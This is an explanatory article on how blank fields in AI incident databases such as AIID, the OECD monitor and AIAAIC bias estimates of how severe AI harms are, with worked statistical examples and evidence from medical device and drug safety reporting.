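# Drawing conclusions about the severity of AI harms from incident data with missing fields

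## What does an AI incident record contain, and what is left blank?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian and a lawyer filing a court document with citations that a chatbot made up. Several organisations record these events in public databases, much as aviation authorities record accidents and computer security bodies record software flaws. Regulators, companies and researchers use these databases to study how often AI systems harm people, how badly, and which systems are involved.

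An AI incident record is a database entry about one event. Each item of information in it, such as the date, the developer or the severity of the harm, is a field. A field is blank when the record does not give its true value, whether the field is empty, contains the word "unknown" or is redacted. Fields are often blank, and this affects even a simple question such as what share of AI incidents are severe, because every answer depends on an assumption about the records in which severity is blank.

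### Three databases

McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, traces the AI Incident Database (AIID) to a 2018 spreadsheet and counts 6,173 reports in it by May 2026. A report is a source document, most often a news article. Anyone can submit one, and editors review it and attach it to an incident record, which may include many reports of the same event. In September 2026, the newest record on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697. The database had at most that many records, because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new records between May and July 2026.

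Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) record a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties, the systems involved and an optional note. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists no field for severity or cause. Editors can include a model's name among the systems involved if a source gives it, but an event can still qualify as an incident when the exact model is unknown. The threshold for harm is deliberately low. A corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension may qualify, so many AIID records describe no serious harm.

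The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies daily clusters of articles about AI-related events. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. Another language model reads three articles on each event and fills in the harm type, severity, affected groups, country and other fields. In autumn 2026 the OECD listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards.

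The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository started in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later opened to the public, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can submit an event, and reviewers check submissions before publication. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in the repository in September 2024. They also compared its fields with AIID's and found that neither database has a field for severity, cause or software version.

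| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Record numbers up to 1697 (September 2026) | About 18,700 incidents and hazards (autumn 2026) | 1,009 incidents, 411 issues (September 2024) |
| Where events come from | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Automated news search | Public submissions and media coverage |
| Who fills the fields | Human editors | Language models | Human editors |
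| Severity | No standard field | Yes | No field |
| Cause | No standard field | Not among the fields the methodology names | No field |
| Model version | No separate field; model named if known | Not among the fields the methodology names | No field; system name only |

Adding these totals together or comparing them directly would be misleading, because the same event can appear in all three databases and each uses different criteria for what counts as an incident. The OECD monitor lists about 850 planned job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident, on the grounds that AI helped make the outsourcing possible. AIAAIC includes smog from a data centre's gas turbines, which Agarwal and Nene argue is not an AI incident. A share of severe incidents calculated from one database therefore describes only that database's mix of events.

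### Severity, cause and version in one record

AIID's record 1691 has detailed information about one field and very little about another. It covers a knife attack in Zürich on 1 October 2024, when a student stabbed three five-year-old boys. The record appeared in September 2026, with a story from the Swiss newspaper 20 Minuten about the indictment. According to the indictment, the man planned the attack in detail, used ChatGPT and practised on beef.

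Severity is how bad the harm was. The essential fact here, that the attacker seriously injured three children, is public. An annotator could rate the incident's severity from the title alone.

Causal attribution is a judgement about whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, and about what went wrong inside or around the system. Atherton and McGregor have editors ask the first question before they accept a record, and "probably not" is enough. They note that a system can be implicated without being the sole cause or having any defect. In the Zürich case, both questions remain open. The man used ChatGPT, but he might have carried out the attack without it. The chatbot might have given answers that it should have refused, or it might have answered harmless questions correctly, in which case there is no technical failure to record.

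A model version is the particular release that was running at the time. The record's title names only "ChatGPT", a product whose users could choose among several models in autumn 2024. Even an exact release name may leave something out. Turri (2026) points out in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* that developers retrain models and update their data over a system's life, and that something can go wrong with each change.

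### Severity scales are ranks

Human annotators have rated severity for a small part of AIID. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, devised the scale, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives its levels, here in shortened form:

- Negligible: minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied.
- Minor: limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties.
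- Moderate: people injured but not killed, or a material effect on financial, property, social or political interests or civil liberties.
- Severe: a small number of people gravely injured or killed, or significant disruption of such interests on at least a regional scale.
- Critical: many people killed, or serious disruption on a national or global scale.

Each level from "minor" upwards also covers harm that nearly happened. An incident that could have killed someone but hurt nobody is "severe" on this scale.

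The severity levels are ordered, but their definitions don't specify how much worse one level is than another, or whether the steps between levels are equal. Averages can therefore mislead. Suppose an analyst codes the levels from 1 to 5. Five minor incidents average 2.0, while one critical incident and four negligible ones average 1.8, so the set that includes a mass killing gets the lower average. If the analyst codes the levels as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instead, the order reverses, and nothing in the definitions favours either coding. An analyst can safely count how many incidents reach a given level, so the example at the end of this section divides incidents only into severe and not severe.

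Severity levels from different scales are not equivalent. For telecommunications and energy networks, Agarwal and Nene propose a scale from "low" to "critical" that measures the extent of an outage. An incident rated "critical" on that scale may be a nationwide loss of service in which nobody dies.

### How much of the data has labels

AIID's own fields omit severity and cause, so anyone who wants them depends on taxonomies, which are sets of additional labels that outside groups apply to the records. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of more than 750 incidents, 214 (at most 29%) had labels from CSET's harm taxonomy and 188 (at most 25%) had labels from Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), a taxonomy of technical causes.

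The share of AIID incidents annotated by CSET has fallen since Paeth and colleagues counted, because CSET has stopped annotating while AIID's record numbers have more than doubled. CSET reports a higher total than they did, nearly 300 incidents annotated between June 2022 and June 2024, but even that is now less than a fifth of the database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that no taxonomy covers all of AIID.

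Information on severity is scarcer than those totals suggest. The newer CSET taxonomy, for which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page gives results, records whether an identifiable entity suffered harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. It does not grade that harm, and CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* leaves severity and spread to future versions of the framework. That leaves the older CSETv0 severity ratings, which cover about 100 incidents. Two annotators classified each of these incidents, but 16 have the severity "unclear/unknown" and 22 have an unknown cause. In 44, the annotators could not tell whether harm had occurred or only nearly occurred.

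GMF annotators record uncertainty about causes by marking each label as "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page in 2026, distributional bias (roughly, training data that misrepresent the people or situations a system handles) appears as a known failure in 39 incidents and as a potential one in another 25. An analyst who merges the two groups treats 25 probable failures as almost certain.

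Automatic labelling is much faster. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows machine-generated labels for 988 incidents. These cover the type of risk, whether a human or an AI was the main cause, the timing and the intent. They don't cover severity, but a separate project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to rate it.

Published comparisons of the databases mostly cover which fields exist, and seldom how often they are filled in. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2022) compared the fields of AIID, AIAAIC and a third collection. They found that the fields covered sector and location well, but covered the causes of harm, its impacts and the responses to it poorly. An audit of completeness would instead report the share of records with a usable value for each field and year. The tallies on AIID's taxonomy pages are only a rough substitute for this.

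### The forms a blank takes

A blank does not always look like one, and an analyst who counts only empty cells will miss many of them.

- Empty. Nothing stands in the field. In AIID this often means only that nobody has looked: Atherton and McGregor do not require editors who revise an old record to research which systems were involved.
- "Unknown". Someone looked and could not tell, as with the 16 unclear severities in CSETv0.
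- "Not applicable". Strictly, no value is missing here, because the question has no answer. GMF looks for technical failures, and a deepfake tool that a fraudster uses may have worked as designed. But Paeth and colleagues suggest simply not applying GMF to such cases, and they then look the same as cases that no annotator has reached.
- Redacted. The database holds the value and withholds it. AIAAIC reserves its data on impacts for paying members, so a user of the free version sees no harm data even where AIAAIC has recorded some.
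- Not yet known. The fact will emerge later. The OECD monitor generates its fields when it adds an event, and it adds further articles for only four days. If a victim dies in hospital two weeks later, the entry may never reflect it.
- Disguised. A missing value sits in the field as if it were a real one.

Disguised blanks are the most harmful, since neither software nor a careful reader can detect them from the data alone. In CSETv0, the field "human lives lost" is "false" for 92 incidents, "true" for 8 and unclear for none. The data look complete, but under the field's definition "false" means that there is no evidence of deaths, so thin news coverage and a confirmed absence of deaths produce the same entry. On the scale of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, "negligible" likewise includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question. Dates can hide blanks too. When AIID's editors cannot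 establish when an event took place, they may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of a news article, and the entry then looks like any other date.

Recording conventions also change. In May 2024, "unknown" was the fourth most common deployer in AIID, with 23 incidents, behind Tesla, Facebook and Google, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). Under the editors' guide of October 2026, editors replace such tags with a role that the sources support, such as "scammers", or leave the identity out. A newer copy of the database will therefore have fewer unknowns than an older one, even if nobody has learned anything more about the deployers.

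### Facts that someone holds and facts that nobody can recover

A blank field does not show whether the missing fact could still be found. Paeth and colleagues call a fact unavailable when the person compiling the record lacks access to it, and unattainable when it is lost or was never knowable. The configuration of a commercial model is usually unavailable because the developer has it but the public does not. The causes of incidents are normally unavailable too. Pittaras and McGregor observe in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI incident happened.

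Developers do not know everything either. A company may not have logged what its system did, or someone may have destroyed the logs. Customers may have adapted the model in ways its developer never saw. No document can completely settle whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system, because that depends on events that did not take place. Paeth and colleagues conclude that some information will stay missing even where the law requires companies to report.

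In the Zürich case, OpenAI may still have account records that show which ChatGPT model answered the attacker. If so, a court or a regulator could obtain that information. No record at OpenAI can show whether the man would have attacked the children without ChatGPT. Follow-up can fill blanks like the model version, but when a blank concerns what would have happened without the AI, an analyst has to carry the uncertainty through to the conclusion.

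### Incidents that never became records

Blank fields and unreported incidents are separate problems that need different remedies. If 400 of 1,000 records lack a severity, the analyst knows how many are incomplete, knows the source and date of each, and can investigate some of them. Unreported incidents leave no record, so nobody knows how many there are, and methods for filling in blank fields cannot recover them.

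Many incidents must go unreported. The OECD says that its monitor probably captures only a subset of the world's incidents. Agarwal and Nene note that reporting to AIID and AIAAIC is voluntary and unrewarded. As of May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of AIID's incidents, and the leading sources were American and British news outlets. A harm covered only in another language, or one that a company settled quietly, had little chance of being included. Even if a database had every field filled in, it would give the share of severe cases among reported incidents, which could be quite different from the share among all incidents.

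### An example with 1,000 reports

The table below contains 1,000 fictional reports, each about a different incident, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Of these, 300 have an official source, such as a regulator's notice or a court filing, and the other 700 rest on news coverage only. The aim is to find what share of the incidents were severe.

| Source | Reports | Severity recorded | Severe | Not severe | Severity blank |
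|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official sources | 300 | 250 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| News only | 700 | 350 | 35 | 315 | 350 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 85 | 515 | 400 |

One obvious method, called complete-case analysis, is to drop the 400 reports with a blank severity and analyse the other 600. Of those, 85 are severe, or 14.2%. Many statistics programs drop blanks by default, so an analyst can get this figure without choosing the method.

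Another approach is to divide the number of reports marked "severe" by the total number of reports, which gives 85 out of 1,000, or 8.5%. A simple spreadsheet count produces this figure, and so does a database that stores "no harm reported" as "negligible harm".

The first answer is two-thirds higher than the second, although both come from the same 85 severe incidents, only because the two methods treat the blanks differently. Complete-case analysis in effect assumes that the 400 blank reports contain severe incidents at the same rate as the other 600, which would mean about 57 more. The simple count assumes that they contain none. Nothing in the table supports either assumption. Which answer is closer to the truth depends on whether the 400 fields are blank by chance, for reasons that recorded fields such as the source can explain, or because of the severity itself.

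## When does a blank field bias an estimate of severity?

Blank severity fields bias an estimate when severe incidents are more or less likely than other incidents to have their severity recorded. An analyst cannot see whether the incidents with blank fields were worse or milder than the rest, so the analyst has to reason about why the fields are blank.

### Three mechanisms

Rubin (1976) asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. Statisticians have since sorted such processes into three categories. To define them, let Y be 1 if an incident was severe and 0 if it was not. Let R be 1 if the database records the severity and 0 if the field is blank, and let X be the other recorded fields, such as the source. P(R = 1 | X, Y) is the probability that the database records the severity of an incident with given values of X and Y.

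Severity is missing completely at random if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1), which means every incident has the same chance of a blank severity field. Suppose an annotation team can rate only 600 of 1,000 reports and chooses them at random. The other 400 reports have blank severity fields, but the 600 are a fair sample of all 1,000.

Severity is missing at random if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). The chance of a blank may vary with the recorded fields, but not with severity among incidents that have the same values in those fields. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. According to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, some manufacturers receive detailed data from their vehicles almost immediately, while others may depend on what customers tell them. Manufacturers that depend on customers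 will probably leave more fields blank. Because every report names the manufacturer, blanks in the injury field are missing at random if each manufacturer omits that field equally often for serious and minor crashes.

Severity is missing not at random if P(R = 1 | X, Y) varies with Y even when X is fixed. NHTSA notes that a company may learn from a vehicle's data that an airbag deployed without learning whether anyone was hurt. The company must send an update if it receives new information, but need not look for any. A badly injured passenger is more likely to sue than an unhurt one, so the company is more likely to hear about serious injuries, and blanks would be more common among milder crashes. Confidential settlements could have the opposite effect if companies mostly pay for silence when the harm is serious.

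Whether severity is missing at random depends on which fields the database keeps. In the example table, 83% of official reports and 50% of news reports have a recorded severity. If those rates are the same for severe and other incidents within each source, severity is missing at random. If someone deletes the source column, the same blanks are missing not at random, because official reports more often describe severe incidents and more often record severity.

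### How large the error is

Let m be the share of reports with a blank severity, r the severe share among recorded reports and b the severe share among blank ones. The true share t is the weighted average of the two groups:

t = (1 − m) × r + m × b

Subtracting t from r gives the error of complete-case analysis:

r − t = m × (r − b)

The recorded mean minus the true mean equals the share of reports left blank times the difference between the recorded mean and the true mean of the blank reports. The same formula works for any numerical field, such as the cost of damage. In the example table, 40% of reports are blank (m) and 14.2% of the recorded ones are severe (r). If none of the blank reports were severe, complete-case analysis would overstate the true share of severe reports by 5.7 percentage points. If 30% of them were severe, it would understate that share by 6.3 points.

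The formula does not contain the number of reports, so a larger database does not reduce the error from blank fields. With 600 recorded severities, the 95% margin for chance variation is about 2.8 points either way. With 60,000, that margin would fall to about 0.3 points, but the error from the blanks would not change.

For a yes/no field there is a second formula, which uses odds, the number of severe incidents for each one that is not severe. Suppose the database records the severity of a share s of severe incidents and a share o of the others. Out of N incidents, it then has N × t × s recorded as severe and N × (1 − t) × o recorded as not severe. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

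recorded odds = true odds × (s / o)

For a given true share of severe incidents, the bias depends only on the ratio between the rates at which severity is recorded for severe incidents and for others. Suppose 20% of incidents are severe, which is odds of 1 to 4. If severity is recorded for 90% of severe incidents and 45% of the others, the odds among recorded incidents double to 1 to 2, so 33% of them are severe. Recording rates of 20% and 10% also give 33%, even though 88% of the fields are then blank instead of 46%. At the lower rates, the severe share among blank reports is closer to the share among recorded ones, and this smaller difference offsets the larger share of blanks. A database with fewer blank fields is therefore not necessarily less biased.

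### Why the recorded data cannot settle the question

The example table rules out one of the three mechanisms. Severity is blank in 17% of official reports and 50% of news reports, a difference far too large to be chance, so the blanks are not missing completely at random. Choosing between the remaining two is much harder. Here are two ways to complete the table:

| Source | Recorded as severe | Recorded as not severe | Blank | Severe among blanks if the rate is the same | Severe among blanks if the rate is double |
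|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official sources | 50 | 200 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| News only | 35 | 315 | 350 | 35 | 70 |
| Total | 85 | 515 | 400 | 45 | 90 |
| Severe share of all 1,000 | | | | 13.0% | 17.5% |

In the same-rate completion, reports with no recorded severity are severe as often as the other reports from the same source, as they would be if severity were missing at random. In the double-rate completion, they are severe twice as often as those other reports, so severity is missing not at random.

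Both completions fit the recorded data perfectly. If news-report incidents with a blank severity field are severe at the same rate as the rest, 10% of all news-report incidents are severe and the database records the severity of half of these, so 5% of news reports are labelled "severe". If the rate is twice as high among incidents with a blank field, 15% are severe and the database records the severity of a third of these, which again makes 5%. The other recorded counts match too. No statistical test can distinguish the two completions, because a test can use only the recorded data, which are the same under both.

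Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, 2008) proved that for any model in which blanks depend on the missing values, they could construct a missing-at-random model that fits the observed data equally well. The two models differ only in their predictions for the blanks.

One example is a survey in Slovenia a month before its December 1990 vote on independence. The government treated staying at home as a "no", so the survey was used to estimate the share of people who would both attend and vote yes. Many respondents answered "don't know" to at least one question. Nine models with different assumptions about those answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%, and four of the nine reproduced the observed answers exactly. Complete-case analysis, which drops everyone with a "don't know", gave 92.8%. Counting every unclear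 answer as a yes gave only 90.4%, because it kept the people who had said "no" to one question and "don't know" to the other, whom complete-case analysis discarded.

The actual result was 88.5%, close to the 89.2% from the missing-at-random models, and Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using such models as the main analysis. But the survey data could not have shown which assumption worked without the vote count, and AI incident databases have no equivalent of that count. There is also no particular reason to expect journalists and companies to leave out severity for the same reasons that Slovenians answered "don't know".

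### Missingness graphs

If the data cannot identify the mechanism, the analyst has to assume one, and it helps to make the assumption easy to inspect. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, do this with missingness graphs. In these diagrams, each field is a point, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and every field with blanks has an extra point, R, for whether its value is recorded. (They code R the other way round, with 1 for a blank.)

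A graph of the example table would have points for source, severity and R. An arrow from source to severity means that the kinds of incident that reach officials differ from those that reach only the news. Severity is missing completely at random if no arrow leads to R, missing at random if the only arrow into R comes from source, and missing not at random if an arrow runs from severity to R.

Mohan and Pearl call a quantity recoverable if some method can estimate it correctly given enough data and a correct graph. When the only arrow into R comes from source, the severe share is recoverable. The analyst weights the recorded severe share within each source by that source's share of all reports, including those with blanks: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13.0%. This is the same calculation as the same-rate completion. Mohan and Pearl show that when severity itself affects R, in general no method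 can recover the severe share, however large the database.

There is an exception, but it requires another field that is never blank, is related to severity and is connected to R only through severity. Suppose every report states whether the AI system controlled a physical machine, and that it did in 60% of the incidents recorded as severe, 20% of those recorded as not severe and 30% of all incidents. If recording depends only on severity, the 60% and 20% also hold among reports where severity is blank. The true severe share t then satisfies 0.6 × t + 0.2 × (1 − t) = 0.3, which gives 25%.

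The same calculation fails on the example table if source replaces the machine field. Official reports make up 59% of those recorded as severe and 39% of those recorded as not severe, but only 30% of all reports. No weighted average of 59% and 39% can equal 30%, so recording cannot depend on severity alone, and source must also affect it in some other way. The data can therefore rule out some assumptions about blanks, but not identify the correct one.

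More tests are possible when several fields have blanks. Mohan and Pearl use a strict definition of missing at random, in which the chance of a blank may depend only on fields that are never blank. Suppose severity and model version both have blanks, but source does not. Among reports from the same source with a recorded severity, the proportion that are severe should then be the same whether or not the version is blank. If the proportions differ, the strict definition fails. If they match, it may still fail.

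This does not contradict the result of Molenberghs and colleagues, who use Rubin's looser definition. For reports where severity is known, that definition allows the chance that severity would have been left blank to depend on severity itself. When severity is the only field with blanks, as in the example table, we cannot test whether the data meet either definition.

### When a regression on complete cases is still valid

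Analysts often want to compare groups of incidents, for example to learn whether incidents involving vehicles are more often severe than those involving chatbots. Logistic regression expresses this comparison as an odds ratio, which is the odds of severe harm in one group divided by the odds in the other. Complete-case analysis can estimate this ratio correctly even when its estimates of the share of severe incidents are biased.

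Suppose 25% of vehicle incidents and 10% of chatbot incidents are severe. The odds of severity are 1 to 3 and 1 to 9, so the odds ratio is 3. If the database records 80% of severe incidents and 40% of the others in both groups, both odds double. The recorded shares rise to 40% and 18%, but the odds ratio is still 3 because the factor of two cancels. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015) points out that case-control studies in medicine rely on this property. Researchers recruit far more sick people than a random sample would contain, but can still estimate odds ratios.

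The following table combines the odds formula with the rules for logistic regression in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*.

| What the chance of a recorded severity depends on | Overall severe share in complete cases | Odds ratio, vehicles against chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Type of system only | Biased if the types differ in severity | Unbiased |
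| Severity only | Biased | Unbiased |
| Both type of system and severity | Usually biased | Usually biased |

The last row is a serious concern for incident data, because reporting rules often cover one type of system and not another. The double-rate completion of the example table has this problem. The recorded odds of severe harm are 2.25 times as high in official reports as in news reports, but the true ratio in that completion is 1.72. In both sources, severe incidents are less likely than others to have their severity recorded, but the gap is wider in news reports, so the factors do not cancel.

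Linear regression, which some analysts use after coding severity from 1 to 5, is more prone to bias from blank fields. If the chance that a field is filled in depends on severity, the coefficients are generally biased unless the true association is zero.

When an explanatory field such as model version has blanks, a regression that uses only complete records can remain valid even if the chance of a blank depends on the missing value itself (Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014, *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR*). For example, a developer might name its newest model in most reports and its old ones in few. A comparison of severity between versions would still be sound if, among incidents involving the same version, severe and minor ones were equally likely to have complete records. It would be biased if the developer named an old model only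 when the harm was minor.

### Trends and changing recording rates

A common response to biased data is to look at changes over time instead of levels. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compare both harm and exposure (the opportunities for harm, such as miles driven) between two periods. They argue that stable biases cancel out in such comparisons if the measurement protocol stays fixed.

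The argument is correct for counts, because the harm trend rests on the ratio of the later total to the earlier one. If a database captures a tenth of severe incidents in both periods, the tenth cancels and the ratio is right. The argument is only partly correct for shares. Suppose the true severe share doubles from 10% to 20%, while the database records 80% of severe incidents and 40% of the others in both periods. The recorded share rises from 18% to 33%, so the direction is right but the size of the change is wrong. The recorded odds that an incident is severe still change by the correct factor.

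The argument fails when recording rates change. In this invented example, each period has 1,000 incidents, of which 200 are severe:

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents | 200 | 200 |
| Severe incidents with severity recorded | 100 (50%) | 160 (80%) |
| Other incidents | 800 | 800 |
| Other incidents with severity recorded | 520 (65%) | 520 (65%) |
| Blank | 380 | 320 |
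| Recorded severe share | 16.1% | 23.5% |

The true share is 20% throughout, but the recorded share rises by nearly half, from below the true figure to above it, and the count of recorded severe incidents rises by 60%. If exposure grew by 10% over the same period, severe harm per unit of exposure fell by 9%, which Mengesha and colleagues classify as "mitigating". An analyst who used the recorded counts to estimate harm would find that it rose by 45% per unit of exposure and classify the trend as "escalating", which in their scheme calls for an urgent response. Their method lets analysts attach a margin of uncertainty to each estimate, but the margin is centred on the estimate, so widening it shows more uncertainty without correcting the error.

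Mengesha and colleagues do state the condition of a fixed protocol, but analysts control only their own protocol. Even if they search the same database in the same way every year, journalists, companies and regulators can change what gets into it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, lists media attention, regulation, product adoption and researchers' tools as changing over time, and concludes that its counts do not estimate how often failures happen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how growing public interest in AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, while incidents that have become routine attract less coverage.

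Reporting delays also make recent data less complete. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. If serious incidents are reported sooner than minor ones, the latest months in any download will look more severe than they will once the remaining reports arrive.

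The rules for reporting automated-vehicle crashes changed in June 2025, partway through one of the trends that Mengesha and colleagues analyse. They count 537 crashes reported to NHTSA in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimate that the miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. They express high confidence in the crash counts, and mention duplicate and incomplete reports but not the rule change.

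According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), companies no longer have to report many minor crashes, such as when another car hits the automated vehicle and causes no more than $1,000 of damage, with no injury or other serious consequence. They must still report severe crashes. The rules also removed most duplicate reports of the same crash.

These changes remove whole records instead of leaving fields blank, but the same odds formula applies, with reporting rates in place of recording rates. The share of severe crashes in NHTSA's data should rise even if driving is no more dangerous, and the fall in crashes per mile will look larger than it was. The fall is probably real, but its size is much less certain. To account for the whole fall, the new rules would have had to remove about 740 reports from the 2025 count in little more than half a year.

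Tracking the share of blanks over time can reveal some changes in recording, but not all. In the invented example, the share falls from 38% to 32%, which should prompt an analyst to investigate. If the recording rate for other incidents had also dropped, from 65% to 57.5%, the share of blanks would have stayed at 38%, and the recorded severe share would have risen further, to 25.8%.

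## Are severe incidents recorded more fully than minor ones?

Severe incidents are sometimes recorded more fully than minor ones and sometimes less, depending on who files the report, which field is blank and how soon after the incident the record is checked. No published study appears to have measured this directly for AI incidents, because that would require finding out how severe the incidents with blank severity fields were. The available evidence is indirect and comes from how incidents reach AI databases, US reports on medical devices that use AI, and drug safety studies that compare the completeness of serious and non-serious reports.

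### From an event to a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. An incident that barely passes may have a record with missing fields. The last column of this table suggests which fields are most likely to be missing.

| Filter | What has to happen | Likely blanks if it happens only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can notice it | Severity, if only some of the harm has come to light |
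| Attribution | Someone recognises the harm as an AI failure | Cause and system involved |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Cause and model version, if the logs are gone |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | Anything the holder of the record keeps private |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Anything that appears only in later coverage |
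| Scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident | Usually none |

The biases compound with each filter. If one kind of incident has an 80% chance of passing each of six filters and another kind has a 50% chance, 26% of the first kind and less than 2% of the second will enter the database.

Severity makes an incident more likely to be recorded mainly when the harm is sudden and visible. Mengesha and colleagues list a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates among the incidents likely to be recorded, but they also list a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral. Terrorism-related incidents have only a moderate chance of being recorded, because governments may suppress them for national security reasons. Slow and diffuse harms are the least likely to be recorded. An example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where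 few people speak English.

Their case study of chatbots and self-harm shows how strong this selection can be. Using figures from OpenAI and other sources, they estimate that in about 4 million US conversations in 2025, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They then searched the OECD monitor for the same year and, after removing duplicates and general articles, found three individual cases, all involving suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm. The 4 million figure is rough, but even if it is far too high, nearly all such conversations are missing from the database.

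### Child-related incidents

Incidents that are recorded can still have missing fields. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor and the rest from AIAAIC and AIID. Annotators categorized each incident by the harm to the individual child, the wider harm to the population or institutions, and the primary failure. For 112 incidents (8.4%), the reporting had too little detail for them to categorize the harm to the child.

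The true rate of blanks in the source databases is probably higher, because Jiao and colleagues excluded incidents whose reports lacked the detail to code both a harm and a failure. Their categories also describe the type of harm, such as psychological or physical, but not its severity. All but two of the 112 incidents did have a category for wider harm, so many of these reports may have described a general problem without saying what happened to any particular child.

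The study doesn't show whether the 112 incidents were worse or milder than the others. When annotators could not confirm from a report that harm had occurred, they could flag a plausible worst case. In a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on these flags was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So two people who read the same report with few details may judge the incident's possible severity differently.

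### AI medical devices

Companies in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 to devices that use AI. They compared the missing fields in these reports with those in reports on medical devices generally.

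| Field | Blank for AI devices | Blank for devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The counts that Babic and colleagues give for the second field, 610 of 943, come to 65%, which is still well above 43%.)

Most of the gap in the table could come from a few products with unhelpful or unreachable users, rather than from AI itself. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor sold directly to consumers, account for 63% of the AI reports. Home users may have little reason to answer a manufacturer's questions. In one report on the glucose monitor, the user refused to troubleshoot with the company, and in another the user never replied to repeated follow-up.

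Babic and colleagues did not compare how often fields were blank in reports of severe and minor events. The FDA's database would hardly allow this comparison, because its only indicator of severity is whether a report concerns a death, an injury or a malfunction. All 943 reports have a value in this field: 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths.

These values are a poor guide to the harm the devices caused. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. The malfunctions include cases where the laboratory system misidentified microbes. Such an error can be life-threatening, but the reports seldom make clear whether it was. The field can therefore overstate severity in some reports and understate it in others, even when it is never left blank.

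Reports on AI medical devices in other countries also vary in detail. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes differences between regulators, manufacturers and individual reports.

### Serious drug reactions

Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to drug regulators. Regulators generally class a reaction as serious if it involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect or another medically important event. Researchers can then check whether the other fields are filled in more completely for serious reactions.

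*Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) compares how often fields were filled in for serious and non-serious reports. It covers 290,079 reports on three classes of diabetes drug, filed between 2014 and 2023. Each cell below gives the share of serious reports with the field filled in, followed by the share of non-serious ones.

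| Database | Patient's age | Reason for taking the drug | How the patient took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% / 38% | 69% / 55% | Not public |
| United Kingdom | 80% / 66% | Not public | 52% / 34% |
| Denmark | 93% / 70% | Not public | 80% / 46% |
| Canada | 76% / 82% | 56% / 76% | 56% / 68% |

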